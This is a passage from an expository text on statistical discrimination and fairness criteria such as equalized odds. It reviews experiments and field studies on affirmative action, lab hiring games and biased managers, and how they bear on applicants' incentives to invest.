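Cotton, Hickman and Price (2020), in *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, explain this pattern with a model in which people far behind their competitors give up. Suppose a prize is worth $20. If a weaker young pupil competes against both grades, studying raises the chance of winning from 5% to 10%, which is worth $1. If the pupil competes against only the younger grade, studying raises the chance from 30% to 60%, which is worth $6. For the ablest young pupil, studying might raise the chance from 60% to 95% against both grades but only from 90% to 99% against the younger one, so reserving prizes for the younger grade cuts the value of studying from $7 to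 $1.80.

These differences play the same role as TPR − FPR in the investment condition. The experiment is good evidence for the first assumption because it assigned pupils to contests at random and the website recorded their effort directly. It also shows that one rule can encourage most of a group and discourage its strongest members, because the incentive in the contest depends partly on ability. The investment game leaves this out, since all members of a group have the same incentive and differ only in their costs.

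Real admissions policies seem to have similar effects. In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied a Supreme Court ruling that allowed affirmative action to resume in three American states. Using national data on the SAT, a college entrance exam, they found positive effects for both white and underrepresented minority students. In Texas, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Most of the improvement among minority students came from the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy did most to raise the return to studying. If the policy had only improved morale, we might expect gains across the whole range.

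The gains among white students do not fit Coate and Loury's game, in which the treatment of one group does not affect the other. They could fit a contest model like Cotton and colleagues', in which tougher competition makes the strongest competitors work harder and the others work less, so average effort can rise or fall.

Neither study separates the two error rates. Suppose a preference raises the chance of admission by 20 percentage points for well-prepared minority applicants and by 5 points for poorly prepared ones. Minority applicants' incentive to prepare then rises by 15 points, but it would fall by 15 points if the two increases were swapped. The Texas results suggest that preferences can encourage effort, contrary to Coate and Loury's patronizing case, but they do not show what would happen if only the false positive rate changed.

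### Hiring games in the laboratory

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) describes a classroom game that can produce Arrow's kind of self-confirming stereotype. Students are randomly assigned to be employers, purple workers or green workers, and workers of the two colours start out identical.

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, ran a similar game with 268 people in 15 sessions. In each round, a worker decided whether to invest and a firm decided whether to hire, without seeing each other's choice. With the standard investment cost, a hired worker earned 1,600 tokens after investing and 1,400 otherwise, while a rejected worker earned 800 after investing and 1,200 otherwise. Investing therefore paid only if the chance of being hired was at least two thirds, and hiring paid only if the chance that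 the worker had invested was at least two thirds.

For the first ten rounds, the researchers tripled the cost of investing for purple workers, which made it unprofitable whatever the firm did. They then made costs equal, later paid firms 200 tokens for each purple worker they hired, and finally withdrew this subsidy. Each stage lasted ten rounds in the basic version:

| Stage | Green workers who invest | Purple workers who invest | Green workers hired | Purple workers hired |
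|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost for purple | 90% | 7% | 91% | 14% |
| Equal costs | 86% | 50% | 89% | 52% |
| Subsidy for hiring purple | 76% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Subsidy withdrawn | 80% | 48% | 72% | 42% |

When costs became equal, the two colours differed only in their history, yet a 36-point gap in investment remained. This supports the second assumption, but the trap was weaker than the theory predicts. Firms hired only 52% of purple workers, too few to make investing profitable, but half of the purple workers invested anyway. Across all versions of the experiment, only 12% of purple workers never invested during this stage.

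The subsidy nearly closed the hiring gap, but the gap returned when the subsidy ended. A much larger subsidy, which made hiring a purple worker profitable even if the worker had not invested, had no lasting effect either. Purple workers' investment rate was 58% before the larger subsidy, 69% during it and 59% afterwards.

Dianat and colleagues are more hopeful about a version in which the smaller subsidy lasted 20 rounds. The hiring gap fell from 20 points before that subsidy to 8 points after it, but only because firms hired fewer green workers. They hired 63% of purple workers in both periods, and purple workers' investment rate fell from 75% to 67%.

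Firms' beliefs help explain why the gains did not last. The researchers asked firms how likely each worker was to have invested, and the answers changed little when the subsidy began. Firms' stated beliefs would have justified hiring purple workers without the payment in fewer than half of cases during the two shorter subsidies, and in 67% of cases during the longer one.

This experiment provides little evidence about error rates because firms had no test for whether a worker had invested. They had to treat investors and non-investors alike, so the true and false positive rates both equalled the hiring rate. In the investment game, that would give workers no incentive to invest. Here, investing raised the pay of those who got the job, so a higher hiring rate encouraged effort. If the chance of being hired is *h*, investing gains a worker 600*h* − 400 tokens on average, which is −88 at a hiring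 rate of 52% and 20 at a rate of 70%.

In games closer to Coate and Loury's, workers invest to produce a better signal, so generous hiring can reduce investment. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment of this kind by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, in which workers invested significantly more after a hiring quota ended than while it was in force.

The two experiments are consistent with each other if effort depends on how much a person gains by investing, as the investment condition assumes, but not if effort simply rises with the acceptance rate. The evidence is better for the direction of the response than for its size. In the earlier experiment by Kidd, Carlin and Pot, which used a similar signal and computerised firms, workers invested more than the theory predicted.

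Experimenters could test the fairness rules directly by giving participants the costs, prize and acceptance rates of the original pass/fail example. If the model is right, the 40-point effort gap should appear under equal opportunity and close when the experimenters raise A's false positive rate to B's level.

### Cashiers and biased managers

Low expectations can also affect people who are already in a job. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 French grocery stores, with 4,371 daily observations. The researchers identified minority workers by names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin, which about 28% of the cashiers had. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days. A computer set their shifts, and they could not request particular ones, so they did not choose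 their managers.

The managers took an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked North African names with words for bad employees. Because biased managers might also be bad managers in general, the researchers compared how much the performance of minority cashiers and other cashiers changed under more biased managers.

When the manager's score was one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers did worse relative to their colleagues on several measures:

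| Measure | Effect on minority cashiers | Average for all cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence rate | 1 percentage point higher | 1.6% |
| Time at work, compared with schedule | 3.3 minutes less | About on schedule |
| Items scanned per minute | 0.28 fewer | 18.5 |
| Time between customers | 1.2 seconds longer | 28.7 seconds |

The true effects may be larger, because a person's score on this kind of test varies from one sitting to the next. Glover and colleagues estimate that this random variation would shrink the measured effects by a factor of about 1.8.

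Over all days, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. With unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers did. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm sets a higher hiring bar for minority applicants because it expects them to perform less well, and that biased managers help make this expectation correct. They cannot rule out that the firm dislikes hiring minority workers. The 9% difference is also based on few observations, since unbiased managers were in charge on only about a ninth of the days.

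This is a self-fulfilling expectation, but it probably does not work through the investment condition. A cashier has the same skills on Monday under one manager as on Tuesday under another, so, as Glover and colleagues acknowledge, the study cannot show whether bias discourages people from acquiring skills. Only 30% to 40% of cashiers received a longer contract, so they had a reason to impress their managers. If minority cashiers worked less because they expected less reward, they should have thought biased managers less likely to recommend them for promotion. Minority cashiers reported no such difference in a later telephone survey, which half of all the cashiers answered.

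The survey instead suggests a lack of contact between biased managers and minority cashiers. Minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and those managers gave them cleaning duties less often. Cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered.

Equalizing error rates in decisions about longer contracts would not make managers pay more attention to minority cashiers. It could even hide the problem if the firm defined a qualified cashier as one who scanned 18 items per minute. The firm would then count some people as unqualified only because a biased manager had slowed them down, and the recorded error rates could be equal even though good minority cashiers were still denied longer contracts.

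Expectations can also persist when effort does not change. A later paper, also called *Experience-Based Discrimination*, models employers who learn about a group only by hiring its members. Employers who have bad experiences hire fewer members of the group and learn less about it, so undue pessimism can last, whereas good experiences lead to more hiring, which corrects undue optimism. A lasting gap in hiring therefore does not by itself show that applicants have reduced their effort.

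### Do applicants know their chances?

Applicants respond to the error rates they expect, which may differ from the real ones. The investment condition then becomes

π = G(ω × (expected TPR − expected FPR)).

Theorem 3 therefore requires equal expectations as well as equal error rates. Suppose the firm in the pass/fail example satisfies equalized odds, but members of B believe their chance of acceptance if they qualify is 0.7 instead of 0.8. Their expected incentive falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which produces the same 8-point acceptance gap as higher costs or lower stakes did.

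People can misjudge their chances even with good information. Dianat and colleagues showed all participants the past investment and hiring rates of green and purple workers, updated every round. Participants' stated beliefs were still somewhat lower than these rates for green workers and much higher for purple workers. Participants chose the best response to their own beliefs 85% of the time, but chose the best response to the public record only 73% of the time. Ignoring the record was sometimes sensible, because it included rounds from before the researchers changed the payoffs.

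Real applicants usually know less. A university may publish how many applicants it accepts from each group, but incentives can differ between groups even when acceptance rates are equal, as one version of the pass/fail example showed.

Applicants could try to learn from people they know. Suppose a member of B knows 20 past applicants, 8 qualified and 12 unqualified, and the firm accepts qualified applicants at a rate of 0.8 and unqualified ones at 0.4. The difference between the acceptance rates she observes will have a standard error of 0.2, half the true difference. To reduce the error to 0.05, she would need to know 320 applicants. And if nobody in B currently invests, she cannot observe how the firm treats the group's qualified applicants. A new fairness rule could then improve her chances without her finding out.

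Quotas are easier to understand. The pupils in Cotton and colleagues' experiment did not need to know any error rates to see that competing only with their own grade would be easier. A firm that uses equalized odds could publish both error rates, but even accurate figures could mislead. Suppose well-connected applicants have an 80% chance of acceptance whether or not they study, everyone else has a 20% chance, and only the well-connected study. If studying makes someone qualified, the figures would show that the firm accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, yet studying would not improve anyone's chance.
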